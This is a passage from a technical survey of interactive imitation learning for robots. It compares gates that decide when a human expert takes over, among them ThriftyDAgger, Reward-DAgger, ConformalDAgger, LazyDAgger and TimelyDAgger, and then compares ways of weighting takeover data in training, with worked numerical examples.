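ThriftyDAgger could not have learned to estimate risk from the demonstrations alone, because they all end in success. The algorithm therefore lets the learner run some episodes without help, ten for every 2,000 training steps in the peg task and five for every 500 steps on the surgical robot. The failure counts in the table exclude these episodes because they are separate from the training runs. The episodes were fairly harmless on the cable task, where software kept the gripper away from the pegs, but a car or a drone would have to crash to provide the same information.

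An earlier system also learned from unassisted runs. In *Fighting Failures with FIRE*, Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020) trained a discriminator, a network that tries to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's. Its output falls below 0.5 when a pair looks more like the learner's. If this happens for enough consecutive steps, the robot stops and a person says whether it was about to fail. Each false alarm raises the required number of steps by one, and each failure that the person had to catch lowers it by three.

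FIRE needs data from the learner acting badly, but nobody has to label individual states as failures. Before training the discriminator, Ablett and colleagues let a cloned policy run for about 125 episodes in simulation. The learners eventually succeeded in more than 80% of runs on three simulated tasks, but the failure predictions did better than ensemble doubt in some tests and worse in others, and did not consistently improve with more data. The predictions could also come late. Ablett and colleagues estimate that a reliable one would need 30 to 50 suspicious steps in a row, and episodes lasted only 70 or 80 steps. Stopping is a safe response only in slow tasks, where nothing happens while the robot waits.

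TAIL-Safe collects its failures in a digital copy of the workplace, which Ahmed and Begum built from 100 photographs in about 20 minutes. They ran the policy in this copy about 500 times per task, moving objects by up to 5 cm, turning them by up to 30 degrees and adding noise. About 40% of the runs failed. They used these runs to train a network that scores each state and action on whether the robot can see, recognise and grasp the object. A second network estimates the lowest score in the rest of the run, because a sum would let several good moments offset one that makes the task fail.

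When the predicted minimum falls below zero, TAIL-Safe adjusts the learner's action in the direction that raises the prediction, for up to ten small steps, instead of calling an expert. This raised success on a real robot from 20–25% to 100% in two tasks, with 50 runs each. But because no expert takes over, there are no new demonstrations to learn from, and the underlying policy doesn't change. The prediction is also only as accurate as the copy, which does not simulate contact and friction. In 8% of the grasps that failed in reality, the copy had predicted success.

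### Takeovers as warnings

People usually take over because they expect the robot to fail, so the states just before a takeover can be used as examples of failure. *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023) used this idea to train a gate without letting the robot fail. In the first round of training, a person watched the robot the whole time and took over when necessary. A classifier then learned to distinguish states shortly before a takeover, states during a takeover, and states in which the robot was running normally.

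Recognising such a state when the robot is already in it may leave little time to react. Liu and colleagues therefore also trained a dynamics model, which predicts what will follow from an action. The dynamics model and the policy both work on a compressed version of the camera images. At each step, the monitor proceeds as follows:

1. The policy proposes an action, and the dynamics model predicts the next compressed state.
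2. The policy chooses an action for that predicted state, and so on for 10 steps. Because the dynamics model is random, repeating this produces 200 different futures.
3. The monitor measures how far the futures are from the nearest states in the demonstrations. If the average distance is above a threshold, it calls a person.
4. Otherwise the classifier judges the futures. If its average estimate of failure is above 0.6, the current state counts as risky, and the monitor calls a person once 5 of the last 10 states have been risky.

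The call is a request to watch, and the person then decides whether to take over.

By the third round, the combined system succeeded in 100% of runs on a simulated nut-assembly task and 98.7% on a threading task, compared with 88.1% and 77.5% for ThriftyDAgger. On a real robot, the figures were 92.5% against 57.5% for packing coffee pods and 82.9% against 70% for assembling gears. Liu and colleagues kept the number of interventions similar across methods, but their own method benefited from a first round that was watched in full.

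They also explain some of ThriftyDAgger's errors. Its estimate of success tended to rise as a task progressed, so a fixed threshold produced false alarms early on and missed failures near the end. Better training would not remove this pattern entirely. The true probability of success is lower at the start of a task, when all the difficult steps still lie ahead, so a low probability does not necessarily mean that the robot needs help now.

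Replacing failures with takeovers makes the gate depend on one person's judgement. If that person steps in needlessly, the classifier learns to call them in similar situations. Each task had only one operator. Of the steps that either the monitor or the operator marked as dangerous, both marked only 21% to 32%, depending on the task. ThriftyDAgger's overlap was 4% to 20%, but it was not trained to match the operator. After the first round, nobody watches between calls, so a failure that the monitor misses leads to no takeover, and the states before it would enter the dataset as normal operation.

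### AIM: predicting future disagreement

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, also try to reproduce a person's decision to intervene. Their gate, AIM, is a network that takes a state and the learner's proposed action and returns a number. Training pushes this number towards −1 for actions the expert took. It pushes the number towards +1 for the learner's action in the same state if the squared difference between the two actions exceeds the average squared difference over the expert's data.

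A second part of the training lets the gate respond to a disagreement before it happens. It pulls the value of each step towards 0.99 times the highest value available at the next step. If a state has a value of +1, the step before it is pulled towards 0.99 and a step ten earlier towards about 0.90. The expert takes over when the value exceeds the 95th percentile of values on states the learner has visited. Without this second part, the learner's success rate in a driving simulator fell from 82% to 57%.

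AIM needs neither failures nor a program that recognises success. But its labels come from action differences, so it predicts future discrepancy rather than failure and may request help when a difference is harmless. The experiments also didn't use a person's sense of danger. The experts were trained neural networks, and even in the first two runs, where the expert was supposed to decide when to intervene, a rule based on action difference decided instead.

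Cai and colleagues report that AIM improves on ThriftyDAgger by 40% in "human take-over cost and learning efficiency". The figure probably comes from success rates on new roads in the driving simulator, where AIM's learner succeeded 82% of the time and ThriftyDAgger's 58%, a relative gain of 41%. AIM did not save expert time in the simulator. Both methods used about 2,000 expert steps, and AIM's expert controlled a slightly larger share of all steps, 24% against 21%. AIM did save expert time in a simpler task, navigating a series of rooms, where it reached 63% success with about 400 expert steps, while ThriftyDAgger reached 42% with 2,000.

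In a small test on a straight road, AIM had learned after 2,000 training steps to call the expert only near some traffic cones and a roadblock. After 4,000 steps it no longer called at all, while ThriftyDAgger was still calling near both obstacles.

### TubeDAgger: staying where the expert goes

*TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) avoids failure data by describing only where the expert goes. It uses a reach-tube, an idea from the verification of control systems. A reach-tube is a series of regions, one for each moment of a run, that contain the states a system is likely to reach from a given set of starting points. *TubeDAgger* computes the tube from the expert's runs before training starts, with a target probability of 80%.

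Each region is an ellipsoid with a centre *c*, a radius *r* and a matrix *A* that rescales its axes. For the learner's state *s* at that moment, the gate calculates

‖*A*(*s* − *c*)‖ / *r*,

which is 0 at the centre of the tube and 1 at its wall. The expert takes over when this ratio exceeds an upper limit and gives control back when it drops below a lower one. With limits of 0.9 and 0.7, for example, a state at 0.95 triggers a takeover that lasts until the ratio is under 0.7. The learner can act quite differently from the expert as long as it stays well inside. The tube may also be stricter where strictness helps: if the expert's runs converge before a narrow gap, the tube narrows there too.

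On the simulated runner HalfCheetah, control passed between learner and expert an average of 84 times before the learner reached a target score, compared with 536 times for LazyDAgger and 109 for EnsembleDAgger. But the final learner was somewhat worse, with a median reward of 9,135, compared with 10,197 for LazyDAgger and 10,790 for EnsembleDAgger. The choice of limits also affects the results, although Lemmel and colleagues present the method as needing no tuning for each task. On a simple pendulum, three pairs of limits gave a perfect score of 1,000, while limits of 1 and 0.9 gave 511.

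Since the tube contains no information about outcomes, the gate cannot distinguish a harmless departure from a disastrous one. The designer can check the tube against known unsafe states, but only if somebody has listed them. The gate also compares the learner with the region for the current moment, so a learner that does everything correctly but slowly may count as outside it. The expert does nearly everything if the tube is too narrow, which reduces training to behavioral cloning, while a tube that is too wide causes the learner to stop improving too early.

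The method also needs an expert that can be run many times from chosen starting states. Lemmel and colleagues used batches of 512, which is easy with a program but hardly possible with a person.

### Reward-DAgger: watching for lost or stalled progress

*Reward-DAgger* uses Robometer-4B, a model that other researchers had already trained on many robot tasks. The model takes the camera images so far and a written instruction, such as "stack the red block on top of the blue block", and estimates progress as a number φ between 0 and 1. The gate uses only the change in φ over time, so it works with any policy and does not need retraining when the learner changes.

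It looks for two patterns. If the robot drops an object, progress should fall, and if it keeps missing a grasp, progress should stop rising. The gate measures both with Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which compares the order of the readings in time with their order by size. It is 1 if progress always rises and −1 if it always falls. For *n* readings without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

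where *d* is the difference between a reading's position in time and its rank by size.

The gate calculates ρ over a short window of 75 steps and a long window of 225 steps. It also calculates Δ, the highest progress in the short window minus the current progress. The expert takes over if either of these conditions holds:

- **Drop:** ρ over the short window is below −0.9, and Δ is at least 0.05.
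- **Stall:** ρ over the long window is below 0.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the short window has only five readings and that progress is 0.46, 0.52, 0.50, 0.43, 0.35 and 0.28 as the robot drops a cup. Over the first five readings, ρ is −0.7, so the gate does nothing. Over the last five, progress falls every time, so ρ is −1. Δ is 0.52 − 0.28 = 0.24, and the expert takes over. If progress had instead fallen steadily from 0.520 to 0.510 over five readings, ρ would also be −1, but Δ would be only 0.01, and the condition on Δ would prevent a call to the expert.

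Now suppose that the long window has eight readings and the robot reaches for a cup but keeps missing it:

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| ρ over the last eight | | | | | | | | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.19 |

The robot stops making progress around the fourth reading, but ρ stays positive until the early rise has left the window. The gate calls the expert at the tenth reading. With the short window, ρ does not fall below −0.5, so the gate never comes close to calling the expert.

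The same delay affects the real gate. In simulation, at 20 steps per second, the windows last 3.75 and 11.25 seconds, and neither condition can apply until its window is full. Even the drop condition needs a steady decline. If φ jumped from one constant level to a lower one, ρ would fall no lower than −0.87, and the call would have to wait for the long window.

#### Accuracy and transfer

To test the gate, the designers collected 200 unassisted runs on each of four simulated household tasks. They used 50 runs from each task to train the competing gates that needed training and evaluated every gate on the other 150. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs in which the gate called for the expert and the share of successful runs in which it did not. Reward-DAgger's best result was at least 0.96 on every task, and no other gate did as well.

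For these best results, the designers chose settings separately for each task from 3,600 combinations, but they always tested a setting on runs they had not used to choose it. A call also counts as correct no matter how late it comes. To reach a balanced accuracy of 0.95, the gate needed an average of 12 to 18 seconds from the start of a failed run, compared with 7 to 9 seconds for 0.80. A full run lasts 40 seconds.

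The designers chose the windows and thresholds above using four simulated tasks together, then used the same setting everywhere. On two further tasks, its balanced accuracy was 1.3 points lower on one and 0.4 points higher on the other than that of settings tuned for those tasks, and its calls came 2–3% later at equal accuracy. Settings chosen on only one task transferred less reliably. With the strictest selection rule, their calls came 21% later on average and 53% later in the worst case.

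Reward-DAgger does not need failures on the new task, but its designers did need failures on other tasks to choose the setting. They picked simulated tasks on which the learner failed often enough to be informative.

#### On real robots

The designers then used the same setting on a real robot arm, with a large pretrained policy as the learner and a person as the expert. The table shows the learner's unaided success rate before training and after two rounds, each measured over 20 test runs.

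| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Move bread from toaster to bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Take a towel and a screwdriver out of a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

Only Reward-DAgger improved the learner on all four tasks. The last task is the most informative, because Robometer's training data included the other three or similar ones. But each run changes a success rate by five percentage points, so most of the gaps between methods amount to a few runs. Replacing Robometer with another progress model while keeping the same setting lowered the final success rate from 80% to 70% for stacking and from 40% to 25% for the marker.

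The real-robot experiments are weaker evidence of whether the gate called the expert in time. To score the combined system, a person looked at the state in which the gate had called and judged whether an expert could still have recovered, but nobody attempted the recoveries. Mistakes in these tasks were also easy to reverse, since an expert can pick up a dropped block and try again. Reward-DAgger calls the expert only after progress has fallen or stalled, and its designers acknowledge that this makes it unsuitable where a failure is dangerous or hard to reverse. They suggest adding a model that predicts the results of an action, so that the robot could call the expert before carrying it out.

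## Setting the threshold and timing the handover

Each of these gates produces a score, and the designer has to set the threshold above which the expert takes over. A lower threshold catches more failures but interrupts more runs that would have gone well. The designer also needs a rule for returning control, because a takeover that ends too soon can leave the learner in the situation that triggered it.

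### Missed failures and needless takeovers

Suppose a learner finishes 15 runs without help, and the designer records the highest risk score in each. In the ten successful runs, the highest scores are 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.75. In the five failed runs, they are 0.28, 0.45, 0.65, 0.80 and 0.90. The table shows what would have happened at four different thresholds.

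| Threshold | Missed failures | Needless takeovers | Cost if both errors cost 1 | Cost if a missed failure costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.42 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| 0.62 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 21 |
| 0.78 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 30 |

If missing a failure and interrupting a good run are equally bad, the two highest thresholds are best. If missing a failure is ten times worse, the lowest is best, even though it interrupts seven of the ten good runs. Choosing a threshold therefore requires judging how bad a crash is relative to an interruption, which the scores don't measure.

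As the learner improves, a fixed threshold can produce fewer useful calls to the expert and more needless ones. With a threshold of 0.42, the gate calls the expert in 80% of failed runs and 30% of successful ones. If 50 of 100 runs would fail, that makes 40 useful calls and 15 needless ones. Once the learner has improved enough that only 10 would fail, the same threshold gives 8 useful calls and 27 needless ones, unless the scores have fallen too.

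A lower threshold usually also brings an earlier call, since a rising score reaches it sooner. *Reward-DAgger* took this timing into account when comparing settings. It capped the share of successful runs in which the gate could call the expert, then chose the setting with the earliest average call in failed runs. It treated a failed run without a call as if the call came on the last step, so missing a failure scored the same as noticing it then.

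### Calibrating on successful runs

Designers usually have more successful runs than failed ones, so many set the threshold from successes alone. *TimelyDAgger* takes the highest score in each successful calibration run and sets the threshold at a chosen quantile of these maxima. At the 90% quantile, the gate should call the expert needlessly in about one in ten successful runs.

The quantile applies to whole runs, and this matters. If the threshold were the 95th percentile of scores at single steps, and the steps were independent, a successful run of 100 steps would finish without a call only 0.6% of the time. In practice, scores at neighbouring steps are similar, which makes the problem less extreme, but a small error rate per step can still cause a needless call in many runs. ThriftyDAgger also sets its budget as a percentile of single steps, but that budget limits calls rather than false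 alarms.

Conformal prediction chooses the quantile so that the false-alarm rate is guaranteed not to exceed a tolerated rate α, provided new successful runs come from the same source as the recorded ones. With *n* recorded successful runs, the threshold is the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest maximum, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 19 runs and α = 0.1, this is the 18th smallest. A new successful run's maximum is equally likely to land in any of the 20 positions among the other 19, and only two of those positions are above the threshold, so the chance of a needless call is at most 10%. A rate of 5% requires at least 19 runs, because with fewer the formula gives a rank higher than the number of runs.

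The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a gate whose score is unrelated to failure can satisfy it and still miss 90% of failures. The guarantee also no longer holds when the source of the runs changes, for example when someone retrains the learner or moves the objects, and takeover designs are meant for these conditions.

### CRSAIL: choosing which states to label

*Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) uses the same kind of calibration to reduce the number of labels needed from the expert. Its rule, CRSAIL, scores a state by its distance to the *K*-th nearest state that the expert has already labelled. If *K* is 5 and the five nearest labelled states are at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the score is 0.6. The expert labels a state only if its score exceeds a threshold *R*.

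The algorithm sets *R* by running the initial clone, scoring every state it visits, and taking the conformal quantile of the scores. If future states were exchangeable with these states, meaning that their order carried no information, the expert would label at most about a fraction α of the future states. Firouzkouhi and colleagues call this bound an idealised reference, because successive states depend on each other and the learner keeps changing.

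The value of α only loosely determines how often the expert is asked for a label. They set α between 0.93 and 0.95, so nearly every state counts as new at the start. But each label brings later states closer to the labelled set, and because *R* stays fixed, requests become rarer. In a simulated pushing task with α at 0.93, the expert labelled only 20% to 38% of the 2,000 training steps, depending on the size of the initial dataset. Recalibrating *R* after each round would have removed most of this decline, since the threshold would have shrunk along with the distances.

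CRSAIL needed about a third as many labels as ThriftyDAgger to balance a double pendulum, and about half as many as EnsembleDAgger in the pushing task, with rewards close to or above the expert's. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it needed a third more labels than ThriftyDAgger. The Hopper expert usually fell after a few hops, so states close to its data were not necessarily good.

In CRSAIL, the learner finishes every run without the expert taking over, and the expert labels the selected states afterwards. This suits a simulator but doesn't prevent crashes. The distance score could still be used to decide when the expert should take over. In *TimelyDAgger*'s failure-detection tests, it came first in two of 15 settings, and *TimelyDAgger*'s own monitor came first in the other 13.

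### Updating the uncertainty as the expert answers

These thresholds come from old data, so they don't reflect later changes in what the expert wants. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2025) introduces ConformalDAgger for this case. The method places an interval around the learner's proposed action and adjusts its width whenever the expert supplies the right action.

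Let *q* be the distance from the learner's action to one end of the interval, and α the share of expert actions that may fall outside. When the expert answers at step *t*, the update is

*q*ₜ₊₁ = *q*ₜ + (ηₜ / *p*ₜ)(errₜ − α),

where err is 1 if the expert's action was outside the interval and 0 otherwise, η is a step size, and *p* is the probability of getting an answer at that step. Without an answer, *q* stays the same.

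Suppose *q* is 5 cm, η is 1 cm, α is 0.1 and the expert always answers. An action outside the interval raises *q* to 5.9 cm, and one inside lowers it to 4.9 cm. Nine actions inside offset one outside, so *q* tends to settle where about 10% fall outside. If the expert answers only a fifth of the time, dividing by *p* makes each adjustment five times as large, so *q* moves to 9.5 or 4.5 cm. On average, this compensates for the missing answers.

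#### What the guarantee covers

Zhao and colleagues bound the gap between the actual share of misses and α. With constant η and *p*, the bound is

(*B* + η/*p*) / (η*T*),

where *B* is the largest possible error and *T* the number of steps. The gap therefore vanishes in the long run, whatever the sequence of states and however the expert changes. If *B* is 10 cm and the other numbers are as above, with *p* at 0.2, the bound is 15/*T*. Over 1,500 steps it is one percentage point, but over 200 steps it is 7.5 points, which allows a miss rate of up to 17.5%. Two hundred steps was the longest deployment in the simulated experiments, and the interval was reset before each one. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments are finite.

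The bound can't hold for every pattern of answers, because *q* never moves if the expert never answers. It can hold only on average over which steps get an answer, and it requires the right value of *p*. People tend to step in when the robot is doing badly. If the designer treats such interventions as random, the method counts too many misses and makes the interval too wide. This problem did not arise in the experiments, because expert feedback that the robot had not requested came at random 20% of the time.

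Even perfect coverage would not make the robot safe, because the misses can all occur in the few seconds that matter. The guarantee also doesn't determine how often the robot will call for help. It calls when the interval is wider than a threshold τ, which Zhao and colleagues chose by hand. According to the appendix of an earlier version, *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024), a low τ made the robot ask for help 70% to 80% of the time before anything had changed. With a very high τ, it might never ask and would depend on the person to step in.

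#### When the expert changes

In simulation, a robot learned to carry a cup to a goal, and the expert switched to a different goal in the fifth deployment. With ConformalDAgger, the expert's share of the run rose immediately from about 20% to about 60%. With EnsembleDAgger, it reached only about 30%, and the retrained learner followed the new goal less closely. This is to be expected, because networks trained on the old demonstrations can all predict motion toward the old goal. LazyDAgger, discussed below, used even more expert help than ConformalDAgger. When the expert did not change goals, all the methods performed about equally well.

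Zhao and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that wiped a line off a whiteboard. When the expert switched from straight strokes to a zigzag, ConformalDAgger triggered more requests for help and learned a clearer zigzag than EnsembleDAgger or SafeDAgger. But ConformalDAgger can detect a change only from the expert's answers. If the interval starts out narrow and nobody steps in, the robot will keep making straight strokes.

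### Asking a question instead

If a robot only needs to know which drawer a person wants opened, answering a question takes the person less effort than taking over. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) let the robot choose between acting, asking a question in words, and requesting a takeover.

The robot samples ten possible plans from its policy. A learned model predicts what each would lead to, and a vision-language model describes the outcomes in text, groups the equivalent ones and estimates how likely each is to be what the person wants. It also gives a probability to "none of the above". Conformal calibration sets a cutoff, and every option above it enters a prediction set:

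- If the set contains a single plan, the robot carries it out.
- If it contains several options, the robot asks the person which they meant.
- If it contains only "none of the above", the robot requests a takeover and later trains on the correction.

Each task has several phases, and what happens in one affects the next, so Yuan and colleagues calibrate on complete tasks. They score each task by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct option in any phase. They collected 80 tasks and aimed for sets that contain every correct option at least 85% of the time. The method assumes that new tasks resemble the calibration tasks and that the predicted outcomes and their descriptions are accurate. If the prediction model wrongly shows a block sliding into its hole, the robot may confidently carry out a plan that fails.

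The robot had to put a cup in one of two bins after ambiguous instructions. It succeeded in 50% of 20 trials with an uncalibrated version, 65% when it could ask questions, and 80% after also training on takeovers. The person controlled 6% of the steps, compared with 10% under human gating and 16% with EnsembleDAgger. Each question counted as one step, which understates the person's effort if they have to stop other work to answer it.

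### Handing control back

A gate with one threshold tends to switch back and forth. The expert moves the robot until the score is just below the threshold, the learner pushes it up again, and the expert has to return. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, measure the resulting burden as

burden = *L* × *C* + *D*,

where *C* is the number of switches in either direction, *L* the time each one takes, and *D* the number of actions the expert performs. Ten takeovers of two actions each cost 20*L* + 20, and two takeovers of ten actions each cost 4*L* + 20. If a switch takes as long as five actions, that is 120 against 40.

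LazyDAgger starts a takeover as SafeDAgger does, when a classifier predicts that the discrepancy is above a threshold, but ends it only when the discrepancy falls below a second, lower threshold. Thermostats use the same method, called hysteresis, to keep a boiler from constantly switching on and off. The software doesn't need the classifier to decide when to hand back control, because the expert's action is known during a takeover and the true discrepancy can be calculated.

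On three simulated walking and running tasks, LazyDAgger made 46% to 79% fewer switches than SafeDAgger. Its takeovers were longer, however, so it didn't always reduce the expert's total burden. On one task, it did so only if a switch took longer than 7.6 actions.

Hoque and colleagues also tried both gates on a real robot that smoothed, aligned and folded a piece of fabric, with ten trials each and no further training. LazyDAgger succeeded eight times with 21 switches and 43 expert actions, while SafeDAgger succeeded twice with 53 switches and 34 expert actions. SafeDAgger often returned control to the robot before the difficult part was over, and five of its trials ran out of time. LazyDAgger's two failures occurred because the gate did not call the expert even though the discrepancy was high, and a better hand-back rule can't fix that problem.

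#### AutoIntervene

If the learner and the expert would finish the task in different ways, the discrepancy between them may never become small, which makes it an awkward test for handing back control. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) instead checks whether the learner's plan resembles something that worked before. It stores the camera images and actions from the training data. At each check, the gate finds stored moments that look like the present one and compares the actions that followed with those the learner proposes. The plan passes if both the images and the actions are similar enough.

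The thresholds for taking over and handing back control come from six successful demonstrations kept out of training. The operator takes over if any of the learner's scores falls within the worst 5% of that score's values in those demonstrations. The learner gets control back once its plan is outside the worst 30% on every score. Either switch requires two consecutive checks with the same result.

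While the learner is in control, the gate searches its memory only for moments near the current stage of the task, because similar images can call for different actions later on. During a takeover, it searches all of its memory, since the operator may have completed a stage.

To test the switching, Tang and Zhi moved a box 5 cm so that the robot would fail to grasp its lid. In all ten of these runs, AutoIntervene called the operator and gave control back correctly. It made no calls in ten normal runs. Their adapted version of LazyDAgger caught 40% of the failures, never gave control back, and made needless calls in 80% of the normal runs. The test covered a single task, and a call counted as correct up to three seconds after the failed grasp, which is soon enough to retry a lid but may be too late to prevent damage.

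The next table shows averages over seven two-armed tasks, each with 25 unassisted test runs per method. Both takeover methods had two rounds of training.

| Training data added | Success | Extra operator time per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | – |
| Ten complete demonstrations | 56% | 466 s |
| Takeovers timed by a person | 69% | 180 s |
| Takeovers timed by AutoIntervene | 80% | 123 s |

Tang and Zhi suggest that people hand back control late, so their recordings include stretches that the learner could already manage. The advantage did not hold on every task, as the person's timing produced slightly better learners on two of the seven and took less operator time on one.

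### TimelyDAgger: learning when to call

TimelyDAgger focuses on when the expert takes over. The expert then finishes the run, so there is no rule for returning control to the learner. The learner is a large policy in which a vision-language model interprets the images and instruction and passes a list of numbers, called features, to the part that generates actions. The gate monitors those features.

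Before training, the software collects the features for the demonstrations and applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which they vary most. For new features *z*, the score is the part that these directions can't explain:

*s* = ‖(*I* − *P*)(*z* − μ)‖,

where μ is the average of the demonstration features, *I* leaves a vector unchanged, and *P* keeps only its components along the main directions. Suppose that there are three features and the demonstrations vary mainly in the first two. If *z* − μ is (3, −2, 0.4), the score is 0.4. The large differences in the first two features don't count, because the demonstrations vary in those directions anyway.

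The initial threshold γ comes from successful runs, as described above. After each takeover, the software uses the expert's first few actions to judge the timing:

- If the expert starts by substantially reversing the robot's last movement, the call was late, and *y* = 1.
- If there is no such reversal and the learner would have chosen nearly the same actions as the expert, the call was early, and *y* = −1.
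- Otherwise *y* = 0.

The threshold for the next run is γ × exp(−β*y*), where β sets the size of the adjustment. With γ at 2.0 and β at 0.1, a late call lowers the threshold to 2.0 × 0.905 = 1.81, and an early call raises it to 2.21. One late and one early call cancel exactly, so the threshold tends to settle where the two are equally common. A run without a takeover leaves the threshold unchanged, even if the run fails, so a threshold that is too high to trigger any calls will stay too high.

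#### What timing did for learning

One experiment compared six fixed takeover times on a simulated robot that had to open a drawer and grasp an object lying in a pose that was not in its training data. The number of expert actions used for training was the same for each takeover time. The retrained robot succeeded 42% of the time with immediate takeover and 78% with takeover at step 80. With immediate takeover, many of the expert actions go to opening the drawer, which the robot can already do.

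The main comparison covered 15 combinations of task and policy, again with equal numbers of expert actions. TimelyDAgger's learner had the highest success rate in 13 of them. It averaged 70%, compared with 52% for Diff-DAgger, 49% for complete demonstrations and 47% for simulated human gating.

The last figure comes from simulations in which the experts were programs and a fixed rule that waited for signs of failure stood in for the watching person, so it does not show that people time takeovers poorly. Takeovers timed by this rule produced a worse learner than complete demonstrations in 12 of the 15 settings. A real person can see a failure coming, and human-timed takeovers beat complete demonstrations both in Tang and Zhi's experiments and in *TimelyDAgger*'s own test on a real robot that inserted a cable, where the TimelyDAgger method did best. The cable test is weaker evidence because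 its designers reported selected sequences of 30 consecutive trials.

### The best moment for learning and the best moment for safety

For learning, the expert should take over just before the part that the learner can't do, but for safety, the expert must be called early enough to notice the call, react and prevent harm. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second, needs 25 metres to brake, and has a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond. The car travels 30 metres before the driver responds, so the call must come at least 55 metres before an obstacle. If the learner drives well until the last 30 metres, waiting until then would give more useful data, but the car would hit the obstacle.

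The drawer experiment could not show this conflict because its designers assumed that the expert program could complete the task from any tested takeover point, so waiting carried no risk. They kept only successful expert recordings for training and did not report how many training runs ended badly. TimelyDAgger's adjustment also treats early and late calls as equally bad, and it counts a call as late when the expert undoes the robot's movement, which is impossible after a crash. A designer more worried about late calls could lower the threshold further after a late call than they raise it after an early one.

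The expert's takeover and the start of the training data can also be timed separately. The expert could take over early enough to be safe, and the software could then drop the first stretch, where the learner would have acted the same way, from the training data. That stretch would still take the expert's time but would no longer use up the training budget.

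## Training on what happened during takeovers

After a run, the designer has to decide how much each recorded step should influence the learner. In a human-gated run, the expert's actions show how to get out of trouble, and the takeover implies that the robot's last few actions were bad. The lack of an earlier takeover suggests that the actions before those were acceptable. Both inferences depend on the timing of the takeover, so they hold only if the expert was watching and reacted promptly. They aren't justified in a robot-gated design, because the gate's score determines the timing.

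### Twenty corrections in a thousand steps

Suppose a robot is learning to put a pod into a coffee machine, and the dataset has 1,000 steps. Of these, 300 come from demonstrations, 680 from the robot acting alone, and 20 from an expert takeover. In the last 15 steps before the takeover, the robot pressed the pod against the rim of the holder. The expert then lifted the pod for 5 steps and spent 15 lining it up and inserting it.

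At the rim, the data contain 15 examples of pressing, coded as +1, and 5 of lifting, coded as −1. If every step is weighted equally, a network that minimises squared error learns the average, (15 − 5)/20 = 0.5, and keeps pressing at half strength. The takeover also has little influence on training as a whole, since a random batch of 50 steps contains on average one of its 20 steps.

HG-DAgger, Kelly and colleagues' method, leaves out the robot's own steps and trains on demonstrations and corrections. That removes the contradiction at the rim. But Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, argue that it can also change the learner's behaviour elsewhere and so cause new mistakes. Their method, Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), keeps the robot's steps as an anchor but gives the corrections the same total weight:

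loss = mean over *D*ᵢ of ‖π(*s*) − *a*‖² + mean over *D*ᵣ of ‖π(*s*) − *a*‖²

Here π(*s*) is the learner's action in state *s*, *a* is the recorded action, *D*ᵢ contains the steps from takeovers, and *D*ᵣ contains the rest. In the example, each corrective step counts 49 times as much as any other step. The weighted average at the rim becomes (15 − 5 × 49)/(15 + 5 × 49) = −0.88, so the robot lifts the pod.

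Mandlekar and colleagues tested IWR on two simulated robot tasks. Operators watched the robot in a web browser and took over by holding a button on a smartphone and moving the phone. Each operator began with 30 demonstrations and then did three rounds of takeovers. The comparison with complete demonstrations used the same number of human-controlled steps.

| Training method | Threading a rod through a ring | Coffee machine |
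|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations only | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| More complete demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| All steps weighted equally | 74.7% | – |
| IWR | 87.3% | 87.5% |

With equal weights, the threading robot reached 76.0% success after the first round and did not improve with two more rounds of corrections. How IWR uses the data seems to matter more than which data it collects. When Mandlekar and colleagues trained with IWR on data collected with HG-DAgger, success was 87.3% on threading and 85.6% on the coffee machine. The threading data came from one person and the coffee data from three. All the figures are for the best saved version of each learner, so they are somewhat optimistic.

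### Sirius: discounting the steps before a takeover

IWR still trains the robot to imitate the 15 steps of pressing, though with little weight. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, remove such steps. Their system, Sirius, sorts the data into four classes: demonstrations, corrections, robot steps shortly before a takeover, and all other robot steps. If a class *c* makes up a share *P*(*c*) of the data and the designer wants it to have a share *P*\*(*c*) of the training, each of its steps gets the weight

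*w* = *P*\*(*c*) / *P*(*c*),

and the loss is the average of −*w* log π(*a*|*s*), where π(*a*|*s*) is the probability the learner gives to the recorded action. Corrections get half of the total weight and steps before a takeover get none. Demonstrations keep their natural share, and the other robot steps get what is left. The next table shows how the methods would divide the training in the coffee example.

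| Class | Steps | Equal weights | HG-DAgger | IWR | Sirius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 300 | 30% | 94% | 15% | 30% |
| Robot, left alone | 665 | 66.5% | 0% | 34% | 20% |
| Robot, before takeover | 15 | 1.5% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Corrections | 20 | 2% | 6% | 50% | 50% |

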